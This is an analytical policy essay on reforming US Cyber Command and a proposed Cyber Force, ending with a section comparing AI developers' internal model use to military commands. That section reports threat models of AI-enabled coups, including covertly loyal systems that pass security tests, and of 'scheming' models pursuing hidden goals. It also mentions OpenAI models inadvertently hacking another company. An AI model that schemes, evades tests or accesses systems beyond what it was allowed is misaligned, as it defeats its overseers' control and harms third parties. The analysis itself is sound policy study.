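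A service chief who neglects these teams may be acting reasonably. If the Army can't fill its armored brigades, its leaders will worry about those first. Admiral Michael Gilday, a former head of the Navy, was asked in 2025 whether he had given the readiness of cyber forces the same priority as ships, aircraft and submarines. He said he had done it "not as effectively".

Erica Lonergan, now a professor at Columbia University, and Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, heard similar complaints from more than 75 serving and retired officers with experience in cyber operations. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, published their findings as *US Cyber Force* (2024). They concluded that recruiting suffered because cyber operations were not a top priority for any service. They were arguing for a new service and withheld the officers' names, so it's hard to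 know how representative the interviews were.

Opponents of a new service describe the same problem with the teams as its supporters do, but disagree with them about the remedy. General Paul Nakasone, who led Cyber Command until early 2024, said he could not get the services to train people consistently to the standard he needed. "Oh, my goodness, that was rough," he told a National Academies committee in November 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former CYBERCOM Commanders Urge Caution on Push for New Military Cyber Service*.

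### What the money changed

Enhanced budget control, the spending power that took full effect in March 2024, has most clearly helped training. Cyber Command previously had to ask each service to spend more on advanced courses. General Timothy Haugh, then its commander, said in July 2024 that the command had written its first full budget in fiscal 2024 and put "a significant amount of money" into the courses itself. He also reported progress on readiness.

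Haugh gave no percentages in the speech, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Following new authorities, Cybercom says it’s making progress on correcting readiness*. Several of his examples were decisions by the services. The Army had introduced extra pay for cyber qualifications. The Air Force had brought back warrant officers, technical specialists ranking between enlisted troops and commissioned officers, after more than 50 years without them. The Navy had set up a dedicated cyber job for sailors in the summer of 2023 because Congress forced it to. At least the Navy's change came before the command had its full budget powers, so those powers did not cause it.

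Very little public data shows whether the teams have improved. The command must report to Congress every year on how well the services meet its readiness requirements, but Haugh gave no numbers when he described that report. GAO has pointed out the drawbacks of rotating people out of jobs that take a long time to learn, but it has not shown that the rotation has slowed since 2024.

In October 2026, the Pentagon told DefenseScoop that more than 21 percent of the Cyber Mission Force had earned higher qualifications since June, but it declined to give details for security reasons. That is about 1,300 people if the force still has roughly 6,200. The number is encouraging, but the department had announced in June that it would pay people according to their qualifications, so some of the 1,300 may have been claiming credit for skills they already had.

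Lieutenant General Chris Weggeman, who used to lead the Air Force's cyber headquarters, thinks Cyber Command no longer lacks authority or money. It has "received all it's asked for", he told Air & Space Forces Magazine, but it has too few experienced people to use its new powers. Special Operations Command had the same problem in the late 1980s and eventually overcame it. A bigger staff would do less to fix Weggeman's other complaint, that the services are slow to act on personnel and careers.

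### CYBERCOM 2.0

Nakasone announced a reform effort called CYBERCOM 2.0 around the end of 2023, partly to answer five or six studies that Congress had requested. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the plan in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The Trump administration first told the command to speed it up, then sent it back for more work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved the final version, which the department announced on November 6, 2025.

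The plan creates three organizations:

- The Cyber Talent Management Organization will place liaison officers with every service to help find, test and keep good operators.
- The Advanced Cyber Training and Education Center will run or arrange specialized courses. If an enemy starts using a new technique, the center is supposed to produce a lesson on it quickly.
- The Cyber Innovation Warfare Center will develop tools and tactics for the teams, faster than the normal purchasing system does.

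The plan would also change operators' careers. Someone who does well on a national team could stay for an extended tour, then work in a cyber unit of their own service, and later teach newcomers. Teams will specialize in subjects such as satellites or power grids, and their members will alternate between missions and periods of training and rest. The plan calls for bonuses to be the same in every service.

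The biggest transfer of authority to Cyber Command is in advanced training, which Nakasone said the command would now run. On most other matters it gets influence rather than authority, and the services keep control of promotions and assignments. The department writes that it will design career paths "informed by" the command. Katherine Sutton, the department's senior civilian for cyber, told the Senate that the plan gives the commander "appropriate input" into how the services staff, train and equip cyber forces.

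An earlier version of the plan had a fourth part, a new model for how each service supplies its teams. Former officials told Breaking Defense that the version Hegseth approved would change how the teams are managed but probably not how the services supply them. They also said the plan mostly makes better use of powers the command already had, which would explain why the department could adopt it without a new law.

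Sutton is responsible for carrying it out. In *Written Testimony of the Honorable Katherine E. Sutton* (2026), she counted 97 tasks, 26 lines of effort and 17 Pentagon organizations that must do the work. Since most of those organizations don't report to her or to the commander, she will need a lot of cooperation from them, or frequent help from Hegseth.

The timetable is slow, according to parts of the internal plan that The Record obtained for *Don't call it Cyber Command 2.0*. The training center, which will be a virtual organization rather than a building, won't be minimally ready until late in fiscal 2028 or fully working until fiscal 2031. Some of the innovation center's duties extend beyond fiscal 2030. The services won't finish phasing in complete support for their tactical teams until as late as fiscal 2032 and 2033. An operator who joined a team when Hegseth approved the plan could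 finish two ordinary three-year tours before all of it is in place.

On August 7, 2026, Hegseth announced the plan again in a video. He said he was "ripping out the bureaucratic debris" and replacing uniform career paths with a merit-based system, according to *Pete Hegseth Unveils Cybercom 2.0* (2026). The main content was nine months old, but he also asked commanders throughout the services to remove obstacles to the changes. His support matters because he can give the services orders, which the head of Cyber Command can't do. The reform therefore depends on how long he and his successors stay interested.

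### Who decides what an operator earns?

Pay was the first real test of these powers. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay, which would start on October 1 and replace the services' own schemes. It covers five jobs, including cyberspace operator and network analyst, and the bonus rises across three skill levels. Troops can earn more by taking on special duties. Operators who do the same work at the same level would receive the same bonus, whichever service they belong to.

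The new pay plan was meant to keep operators in uniform, but it would have cut the pay of many who might soon be deciding whether to stay. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’*, reports that some troops faced cuts of $100 to $1,000 a month. A Pentagon chart showed that people at the basic and senior levels in nearly all of the five jobs would have been paid less under the new plan than under the Army's.

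On the day the scheme started, the department signed a memo postponing the cuts. Eligible troops get the higher of the new and old pay until September 30, 2027. Operators in other jobs keep their service's existing pay. The department says it will review the deadline before the end of the year.

The services therefore kept their existing pay schemes for another year, but they don't have the final say on pay. Service secretaries must submit new pay plans by January 1, 2027, which go through Sutton's office to the Pentagon's personnel office for approval. In the process Lawrence describes, the head of Cyber Command has no formal vote, even though the pay is supposed to keep that officer's teams together.

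This episode gives some support to both sides of the argument about a new service. The Secretary of Defense's civilian staff imposed one pay scale on four services, which suggests that determined officials can fix some of the inconsistencies without creating a new service. But the change took months and they had to delay part of it at the last minute, whereas a single service would have had one cyber pay scale from the start.

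### Why special operations recruits are different

Much of what Congress has done for Cyber Command follows the example of Special Operations Command. In *Building the Future U.S. Cyber Force*, Lonergan and Montgomery (2025) call this "policymaking by analogy" and argue that the analogy does not hold for personnel.

Special Operations Command can choose from soldiers and sailors whom the services would want anyway. The Army looks for fit, disciplined people who can work in a team under fire, qualities that also suit a Green Beret. A good sergeant who tries out for Special Forces and fails is still useful to the Army. The command can therefore leave most recruiting and basic training to the services and concentrate on selection and advanced skills.

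A talented hacker may be a poor match for that system. He or she might never consider enlisting, might fail the fitness test, or might not want to lead a platoon, which services tend to reward with promotion. Lonergan and Montgomery think the services aren't set up to attract the ideal cyber recruit. If they are right, better selection won't help enough, because many of the best candidates never apply.

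The first recruiting project under CYBERCOM 2.0 seems open to this objection. Sutton told the Senate that the pilot would use aptitude tests to find talent among service members outside the cyber teams, which is roughly how special operations units find many of their members. The pilot may work better than the critics expect. The Cyber Mission Force needs only several thousand operators from a military of about two million, so there could be plenty of undiscovered programmers in unrelated jobs, though their services would have to let them go.

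Lonergan and Montgomery's second argument is that four services are running four systems to produce nearly the same specialist. Breaking into a server takes much the same skills whether the operator is a sailor or a soldier. It makes sense for separate services to produce Navy SEALs and Army Rangers, because fighting from the sea takes different skills from fighting on land.

That is true of the people who attack distant networks, but less true of those who work alongside other forces. A fleet or an infantry division may need someone who understands both its equipment and its plans. The Congressional Research Service lists this as one of the main objections to a separate service, which might be slow to send the right person when a ship needs help.

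The third difference they give is that Cyber Command can do little when a service fails to meet its standards. Legally, the same is true of Special Operations Command, whose head can't promote a Green Beret either. The practical difference may be that a service usually takes pride in its special operations units. No service has a similar attachment to its cyber teams, which work mostly in secret and from office buildings.

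Even supporters of a separate service think the special operations model can take different forms. In *Beyond Binaries*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Lonergan and five coauthors called the choice between that model and a new service a "false binary" and wanted more discussion of how either would find and manage people in practice.

### The proposal for a Cyber Force

A Cyber Force would restore the split between providing forces and employing them. The new service would recruit, train and equip cyber troops, and Cyber Command would direct them in operations, as European Command does with an Army brigade. Representative Dan Daniel wanted a similar service for special operations in the 1980s.

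| | Under CYBERCOM 2.0 | With a Cyber Force |
|---|---|---|
| Who recruits operators? | Four services, with advice from Cyber Command | Cyber Force |
| Who gives basic training? | Four services, to Cyber Command's standards | Cyber Force |
| Who runs advanced training? | Cyber Command | Cyber Force |
| Who promotes and assigns operators? | Four services, with input from Cyber Command | Cyber Force |
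| Who directs cyber operations? | Cyber Command | Cyber Command |

The strongest argument for a separate service is that cyber will come second in the existing ones, however good their leaders' intentions, because the Army has to win land battles and the Navy has to keep ships at sea. In *The US military is not organized for cyber war* (2026), Lonergan and Montgomery wrote that cyber has become everyone's responsibility "and therefore no one's first priority". They insist that creating a new service would not be a judgment against Cyber Command, which they think does well with what the services give it.

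Joshua Stiefel, a former House Armed Services Committee staff member, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Can the Latest Plan for CYBERCOM Stave Off Calls*, that having one command both build and employ forces "has never worked" and that no other combatant command does both. He seems to overlook Special Operations Command, which does both and has a mixed record.

Stiefel also said that when combatant commanders clash with service chiefs, the chiefs win "100 percent of the time". That is too strong as well, since the Navy lost its fight to keep the SEALs in 1987. Stiefel's point is better supported by disputes over careers, because a commander can take one large dispute to the Secretary of Defense but can't do that every time the Air Force reassigns a captain.

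In June 2026 a commission that Stiefel co-chaired published a plan for building the service. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran the project with FDD, and Lonergan and Montgomery took part. The commission deliberately did not reopen the question of whether the country needs a Cyber Force, according to FDD's transcript of the press call, *Findings of the Commission on Cyber Force Generation* (2026). Its report is therefore weak evidence that Congress should create a new service, though it is useful for understanding what one might look like.

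The commission proposed a service with about 20,000 active-duty members, up to 5,000 National Guard members and 6,000 civilians. Everyone in uniform would be a commissioned or warrant officer, as in the US Public Health Service, partly so that the new service could pay skilled people more. Some experts objected to having no enlisted troops, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Cyber Force With No Enlisted?* reports.

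The new service's initial budget would be $10 billion to $11 billion. The services and other organizations apparently already receive most of this money for cyber work, according to Stassis (2026) in *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion*. The department's 2027 request for cyberspace operations was $7.7 billion, and pay for 20,000 service members, at roughly $100,000 each, would add $2 billion. The commission's estimate is therefore plausible if the new service inherits most of today's budget for operations. The extra cost to taxpayers would come mainly from new headquarters, schools and support staff, and would be well below $10 billion.

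The Congressional Research Service also mentions an estimate of $20 billion a year to run a cyber service. That is almost as much as the department requested for all its cyber activities in 2027, including $12.1 billion for cybersecurity. A service that cost so much would probably also protect the whole department's networks, which the commission doesn't want.

The commission expects the force to need 12 to 18 months to reach initial operating capacity, when it could do some useful work. The full build would take longer. Lonergan and Montgomery's 2025 plan has three months of preparation followed by about two years of gradual growth. The Cyber Mission Force, which is much smaller, took six years to fill its original teams.

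### The case for waiting

Haugh and Nakasone both told the National Academies committee to give CYBERCOM 2.0 time. Haugh argued that it would improve the teams sooner and at less cost than a new service, which would need an act of Congress and years of organizing. He said that if CYBERCOM 2.0 failed, a new service would still need the same training and career reforms, so little of the effort would be wasted. Nakasone was more worried about bureaucracy, which he called "one of the great killers of ingenuity and agility" in cyberspace.

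Haugh's point about wasted effort is good, but his point about speed looks weaker because the department doesn't plan to complete the training center until fiscal 2031. Supporters of a new service can reasonably reply that it would be well under way by then. Haugh and Nakasone also spent years building the present system, and CYBERCOM 2.0 began under Nakasone, so they may be inclined to think well of it.

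A former senior officer at the command told Air & Space Forces Magazine that advocates of a Cyber Force were much clearer about the solution than about the problem. If the problem is that companies pay skilled hackers far more, a Cyber Force would have to compete with the same companies. It could offer longer tours and promotion based on technical skill, which might persuade some people to accept lower pay. But its supporters haven't shown how many would stay, and the existing services could offer the same things.

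Creating a new service would also risk disruption, because it would have to move thousands of operators, redesign their career paths and settle who owns which schools and tools while those operators were still working against China and other adversaries. Cyber Command would have to hand over most of the service-like powers that Congress has given it over the past decade. It might also have to give the Cyber Force its main software programs soon after taking them over from the existing services.

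Haugh's last objection was that nobody can say exactly what a cyber service would cover. The department has about 225,000 people in cyber jobs, broadly defined, and 15,000 networks. He thought a Cyber Force that had to defend all those networks might neglect its combat teams. The commission responds by proposing to leave their defense to the services, which own and run the networks.

This is sensible, but it only partly restores the split. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that defending the department's networks is currently Cyber Command's first mission. The command would still depend for that mission on the services whose lack of interest was the main reason for creating a Cyber Force.

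### The example of the Space Force

Supporters of a separate cyber service often point to the Space Force. Before Congress created it in December 2019, the Air Force built most of the military's space forces, and critics said the Air Force favored aircraft. Now the Space Force recruits and trains specialists, and US Space Command, a combatant command, directs them in operations. The Space Force belongs to the Department of the Air Force, much as the Marine Corps belongs to the Department of the Navy, so it didn't need a new civilian department.

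A Cyber Force would be harder to set up than the Space Force was. Most of the Space Force's first members came from a single service, while a Cyber Force would have to combine people from four. Haugh also pointed out that the Space Force had a simple boundary, because it could take responsibility for everything above a certain altitude. Computer networks have no similar boundary, since ships, tanks and personnel offices all contain computers, and somebody would have to decide which of those computers belong to the Cyber Force.

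Separating the roles also hasn't ended arguments over who does what. A former senior Cyber Command official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Space Force and Space Command "want to do each other's jobs", and expected the same to happen with cyber. He also complained about how much attention the new service gave to its uniforms, flag and song. He spoke anonymously and gave no examples of missions that had suffered, so his remarks are mainly a warning that friction will continue. A better test would be whether space units are more ready and keep more of their specialists than they did under the Air Force, but neither side in the cyber debate has relied on figures for readiness or retention.

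The choice of parent department could matter too. The commission offered Congress two options, a service inside the Department of the Army or a separate military department. The Army option would be quicker, because the new service could use existing offices for pay, bases and contracts. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Push for Separate ‘Cyber Force’ Builds, but Questions Remain* reports that the commission saw a risk that the new service would be neglected beside the much larger Army. Some members thought the Army had struggled culturally to make room for cyber operators. A Cyber Force created to escape the existing services' priorities could then have to compete with tank programs for the attention of the Secretary of the Army.

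### What Congress decided in 2026

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed the Army option as an amendment to the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee rejected it in June, 14 to 13. Nextgov's *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate* (2026) reports that nine Democrats and four Republicans voted for it, and ten Republicans and four Democrats voted against. Gillibrand's office said she would keep trying.

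Opponents of the amendment mainly argued that Congress should wait for the results of a study it had already ordered from the National Academies, comparing ways of organizing cyber forces. Senator Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who chairs the cyber subcommittee, said, "We're not sure this is the right time." He also thought artificial intelligence was changing how the military should protect its networks, according to The Record's *Cyber Force not included in Senate defense policy roadmap*. Several of the 14 may therefore have voted to wait rather than to keep the present system for good.

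The National Academies study will consider whether to improve the current system, create a new service or combine the two. It will also examine costs, recruiting and who should look after networks. In June, The Record expected the study to be finished by the end of the year. The National Academies do not appear to have published it as of early December.

The committee did put other cyber measures in its bill, including an independent review of whether Cyber Command has the organization and resources to handle its growing powers. Another measure would create an Under Secretary of Defense for Cyber, Information, and Networks, who would be both the Pentagon's chief information officer and the Secretary's principal cyber adviser. Sutton is the adviser now, and her office and the chief information officer's have been arguing over which is responsible for cyber operations. The change would take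 effect after two years, in the middle of the long schedule for CYBERCOM 2.0, and might well take that reform away from the office now running it.

The House passed its own version of the authorization bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Congress does not appear to have enacted a final version by early December, so the independent review and the new under secretary remain proposals.

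Stiefel, who had worked on such laws for almost seven years, said in June that Congress could not give Cyber Command more authority without taking some from the service chiefs. Congress could do that without creating a Cyber Force, for example by letting the command's head approve the reassignment of every operator on its teams. The services would object, but they would lose much more if Gillibrand won the one additional vote she needs for a Cyber Force.

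## How far do AI developers resemble these two commands?

Like the two commands, leading AI developers build a powerful capability and use it themselves, often before anyone else can. In some respects they combine building and using more completely, because they also decide when to use their models and control their employees' careers. Unlike the commands, they have no legal authority to use force, and they sell access to what they build.

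### How developers use their own models

After Anthropic trains a new version of its AI model, Claude, the company's engineers can use it to write software, run experiments and look for security flaws before any customer can try it. Researchers call this internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it narrowly, as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. A company may also keep using a model internally after releasing it, sometimes with fewer restrictions than customers get.

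Coding is the best-documented use. Stix and colleagues write that AI was generating more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later put the share at his own company at about 90 percent. He also said that Claude was "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Sam Altman of OpenAI wants "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". Both men sell AI and have reason to make it sound impressive, but it would be odd for companies to build such good tools for programmers and not use them.

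Developers also use their models for security research. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic methods. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

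The version of a model that employees use can differ a lot from the one customers get. Kwon and Casper write that companies often internally use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, including harmful ones. An internal system may also have permission to change the company's code or start training another model. Outsiders have very little evidence about how common such permissions are.

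### The weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet messages and payments private. Researchers at each company made their discoveries separately, "while testing unreleased models", according to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026).

In military terms, each company was both provider and employer, because its own researchers used the model it had built. The companies mention no outside approval for the tests in their account. They say they "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and have since consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when".

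According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the public first heard about the discoveries on December 2, when three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, announced that American companies had disclosed findings affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. They haven't named the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They said the weaknesses don't affect the government's new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

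It isn't clear who made the final decision about what to withhold. The companies wrote of "consultation", which suggests that they did, but they would have found it hard to publish details over the government's objections.

Outsiders can't check much of this account. The Secretary of Defense must notify Congress within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation, but the companies didn't define "promptly". Without the dates of discovery, outsiders can't tell how long the companies waited.

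The official warnings were also hard to interpret. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, while the three federal bodies together found no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief, Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if the weaknesses are serious but hard to exploit soon, but readers can't judge that without knowing which algorithms are affected.

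The government also has mixed interests in such a discovery, because a secret weakness in widely used cryptography could help the NSA spy on foreigners but make American systems harder to protect. In this case the NSA publicly urged a switch to the new standards, which favors protection.

Finding a weakness is closer to weapons testing than to a military operation, because it isn't an attack. With software, though, testing is closer to use, since an attacker who knows about a weakness has already done much of the work of an attack.

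### What a few people could do

Some researchers worry about what a few people could do with a model that nobody else has. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. A coup normally needs many helpers, some of whom may refuse.

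They describe three ways around that obstacle. Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI project could build systems secretly loyal to him, such as military robots that pass every security test and later help him take over. Or a few insiders could keep the best model to themselves and use its skill at planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking to gain power step by step.

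The boat strike of September 2, 2025, suggests why helpers matter, though the comparison with AI companies is an inference. The analysts, lawyer and SEALs who worked with Admiral Bradley didn't stop the second strike, but any of them could have objected at the time or talked to Congress afterwards. The head of an AI company who wanted to break into a rival's network might not need anyone's help if the company's best model could do it alone and he could turn off the logs.

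Davidson and his coauthors are forecasting the risk of a coup from AI systems that surpass people at most of the relevant work. The cryptography findings give their argument some support, because a small number of people apparently knew for a time about weaknesses that spies and criminals would have paid for. But there is no sign that anyone misused the knowledge. And since two companies made such discoveries separately, one company would probably struggle to keep such a secret to itself for long.

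Competition protects the public less if one company pulls far ahead. Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, think this could happen. A company that uses AI to speed up its research gets better AI, which speeds up the research again. It may then release less to the public to avoid helping its competitors.

They also worry about losing control of the AI itself. They call a model "scheming" if it covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. If a company unknowingly used such a model to automate its research, the model could gain access to computers, code and the training of its successors.

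Their remedies include testing for scheming before internal use, limiting which employees can use the strongest models, and planning for emergencies with governments. They also want each company to set up a team and a board to supervise internal use, and to tell selected government agencies what its internal systems can do. They acknowledge a "significant information gap" about current practice, so much of their analysis concerns what companies could be doing.

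Davidson and his coauthors put more weight on sharing. They want developers to give several outside parties access to their best systems, and governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. That would make it harder for one small group to have a capability that nobody else could match.

### Do builders find faults sooner?

Anthropic and OpenAI defend their testing by saying that "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act". This is a strong argument, because if they had released the models without such tests, a criminal might have found the weaknesses first.

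They also cite Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, who wrote that same week that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two separate findings are decent evidence that she is right. In July another cryptographer, Matthew Green, welcomed the timing of AI's progress, because the world is choosing new algorithms now and can still reject the weak ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's researchers weakened HAWK, for example, before any working system was at risk.

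These are faults in other people's systems, and it is less clear that internal use is a good way to find faults in the model itself. Stix and colleagues expect companies to often discover safety problems only after something fails, when employees are already relying on the model. Unlike a prototype boat, a model that can change its developer's code may do some damage before anyone rejects it.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI, which built the models and was well placed to notice the problem, later reported that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

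Even where builders find faults sooner, that doesn't mean they should decide alone how to respond. A company could test its own models and let an outside inspector see the results as they come in.

### Rules on internal use

California and New York both have laws that explicitly cover internal use. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from internal use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but developers may redact parts to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

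The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, these summaries are due every three months or at another reasonable interval. Kwon and Casper point out that the office gets only summaries, without the test data, and has no independent way to verify them. Lawmakers also left key terms undefined, such as how "extensively" a company must use a model.

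Developers in California have 15 days to report a safety incident, and state law protects some employees who report problems. Under New York's RAISE Act, as Kwon and Casper described it in January 2026, developers have 72 hours and must register with the state, but the act does not protect employees who report problems.

In the European Union, the AI Act sets out developers' duties, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. As Kwon and Casper read the Act, a company can come under it by putting an AI system "into service" for its "own use". The Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses only for scientific research, so the exemption probably doesn't cover a model that also writes the company's commercial software.

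A developer in Europe has to document much less about a model it keeps inside the company than about one it puts on the market. It must write a detailed report on a powerful model it puts on the market, but for internal systems the main document is the company's general safety framework. The developer must reassess a powerful model after a material change, but it decides which changes are material. It must report serious incidents at any stage.

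A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would give US regulators the right to request code, data and models. But Kwon and Casper found that regulators could enforce the rules only once a company released a system, so a company that kept its best model entirely to itself would escape enforcement.

The federal government has relied on promises instead. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord with President Trump. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems behave as the designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also said they would try to ensure that their AI doesn't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is what happened in the Hugging Face incident.

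Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies accepted deadlines in early December. By December 31, each is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

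The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "almost like a constitution", and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish. As reported, the commitments don't specifically include audits of internal use. An auditor who looked only at released models could miss the systems with the fewest safeguards.

### Developers and commands compared

The table compares AI developers with the two commands. The last column is inference, and so are the entries for developers on needs and careers, which are based on the assumption that developers run like ordinary companies.

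| Question | The two commands | AI developers | How alike? (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the money come from? | Congress | Investors and customers | Not very. Congress can't stop a project by refusing to fund it |
| Who decides what is needed? | Mainly the commander | The company | Very. The future user approves the request |
| Who authorizes use? | The President or the Secretary of Defense, through the operational chain | The company, for ordinary internal use | Partly. Developers have more freedom |
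| Who controls careers? | The military services, for troops | The company | Not very. Developers join the roles more fully |
| Who inspects from inside? | An inspector general who works for the commander | A safety team and a hired auditor, due by December 31, 2026 | Very. The inspectors depend on the organization they inspect |
| Who supervises from outside? | An assistant secretary of defense, Congress and its auditors | State and European regulators, and the courts | Partly. Both depend heavily on what they are told |

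The most important difference may be who controls people's careers. A SEAL who objects to an order from Special Operations Command still depends on the Navy for promotion, but an engineer who objects to how her company uses a model depends on that same company for her salary, her next job there and perhaps her shares. Whistleblower protection helps only if she knows about the problem and the law covers her.

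Developers may also lack a skeptical buyer, as Special Operations Command did with its Armed Overwatch planes. Research teams in an AI company compete for computers, so a proposal might meet more resistance than the planes did, but all those teams answer to the same executives.

Outside supervisors have limited access to both Special Operations Command and AI developers. The assistant secretary for special operations has had trouble getting into the command's meetings, and California's emergency office reads summaries that the AI companies write. The assistant secretary at least knows which aircraft the command is buying, while regulators may not know that an internal model exists.

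### Where the comparison breaks down

A command can legally attack an enemy when the President or the Secretary of Defense orders it to. A developer that deliberately broke into another company's network would normally be committing a crime. Courts can therefore punish a developer for conduct that might be lawful for Cyber Command, but only if someone discovers it.

AI developers are privately owned, so they don't face the check that worked best on the commands, the annual vote on funding. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Public companies have to tell investors more about their risks, which may help outsiders, but their shareholders also expect growth.

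Commercial customers provide a kind of inspection that special operations forces never get. Many outsiders try a released model, and journalists and competitors readily publicize its faults. This doesn't help with unreleased models, and it may not help with the most dangerous abilities of released ones. When OpenAI announced a broad release of its Astra model in September, it initially limited the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant fewer outsiders could examine those capabilities.

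Software can also be copied, unlike a SEAL team, which takes years to train and can only be in one place at a time. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and a thief who obtained its files could run copies too. Misuse could therefore happen on a much larger scale. Copying also makes inspection easier, since a company can give an auditor the same model its engineers use.

The 2020 review of Special Operations Command attributed weak training and leadership to constant deployments. Models don't get tired, so this finding doesn't apply to them directly. The nearest equivalent would be a company that gives its people and computers so much product work that they have little time for safety testing. That is a plausible risk, but the command's history isn't evidence that it is happening.

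AI developers can combine building and employing more closely than these two commands do. Special Operations Command's missions don't produce the next generation of SEALs, but a developer can use its current model to help build the next one. If the current model has a hidden fault, using it this way may also affect its successor.

### When the military is the customer

When the Department of Defense buys an AI model, the two roles separate again, with the company building the model and the military using it. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether the company could keep any say in how the military used its models.

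Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

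On March 3 Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. This account comes from a court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and judges have disagreed about the resulting designations. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them. She found that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

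On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November Morse thought the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

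The Pentagon wanted roughly the rule that applies to the services. The Army builds a brigade, but it can't forbid European Command to use the brigade for a particular lawful mission. Voters can replace the President, who is responsible for that mission, but not Anthropic's chief executive. However, the Army and European Command both answer to the Secretary of Defense, who can settle their disputes with an order. A private company normally decides what it sells and on what terms, and a customer who dislikes them can buy from a competitor.

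Anthropic's two limits also rest on different kinds of knowledge. The company argued that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Builders are well placed to judge that, and a commander should want to hear it, just as CV-22 crews would want to know that a gearbox might fail. The company also argued that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It may well be right, but building Claude gives it no special expertise on rights, and Congress and the courts have a better claim to decide the question.

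The separation is also less complete than with tanks. Once the Army has a tank, the manufacturer can't easily block a particular use of it. A developer trains a model to do some things and refuse others, and that training still affects the model's behavior after the military starts using it. This makes Katsas's concern about constrained models hard to dismiss, even if Anthropic's two limits were reasonable.

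The government still depended on Anthropic after the department excluded the company from its systems. Nine months after Hegseth called Claude a supply chain risk, the NSA, part of his department, was warning the country about cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had found.
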